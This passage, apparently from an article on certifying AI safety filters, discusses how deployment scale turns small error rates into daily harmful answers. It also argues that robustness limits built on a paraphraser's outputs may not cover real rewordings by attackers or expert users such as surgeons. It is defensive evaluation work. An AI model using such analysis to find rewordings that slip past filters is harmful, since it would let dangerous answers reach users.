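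The size of the deployment still matters. Angell and colleagues calculate that if each of a million queries a day has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the system will produce about one harmful answer a day. At that volume, a limit of 0.3 percent would allow up to 3,000 failures a day. That might be acceptable for a filter that keeps a chatbot from giving casual health tips, but not for one meant to catch overdoses.

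The average also has to be over the right texts. A limit based on 1,000 outputs of g applies to people's rewordings only if people reword text roughly as g does, but repeated paraphrasing tends to return to the same few wordings. Honest users also write text that g handles badly. A surgeon's question about abscess drainage is as hard to paraphrase as it would be if an attacker had chosen it. A designer who wants a certificate for accidental rewording therefore has to collect rewordings from surgeons as well as casual users, and check how many of each group's wordings the perturbation sets contain.
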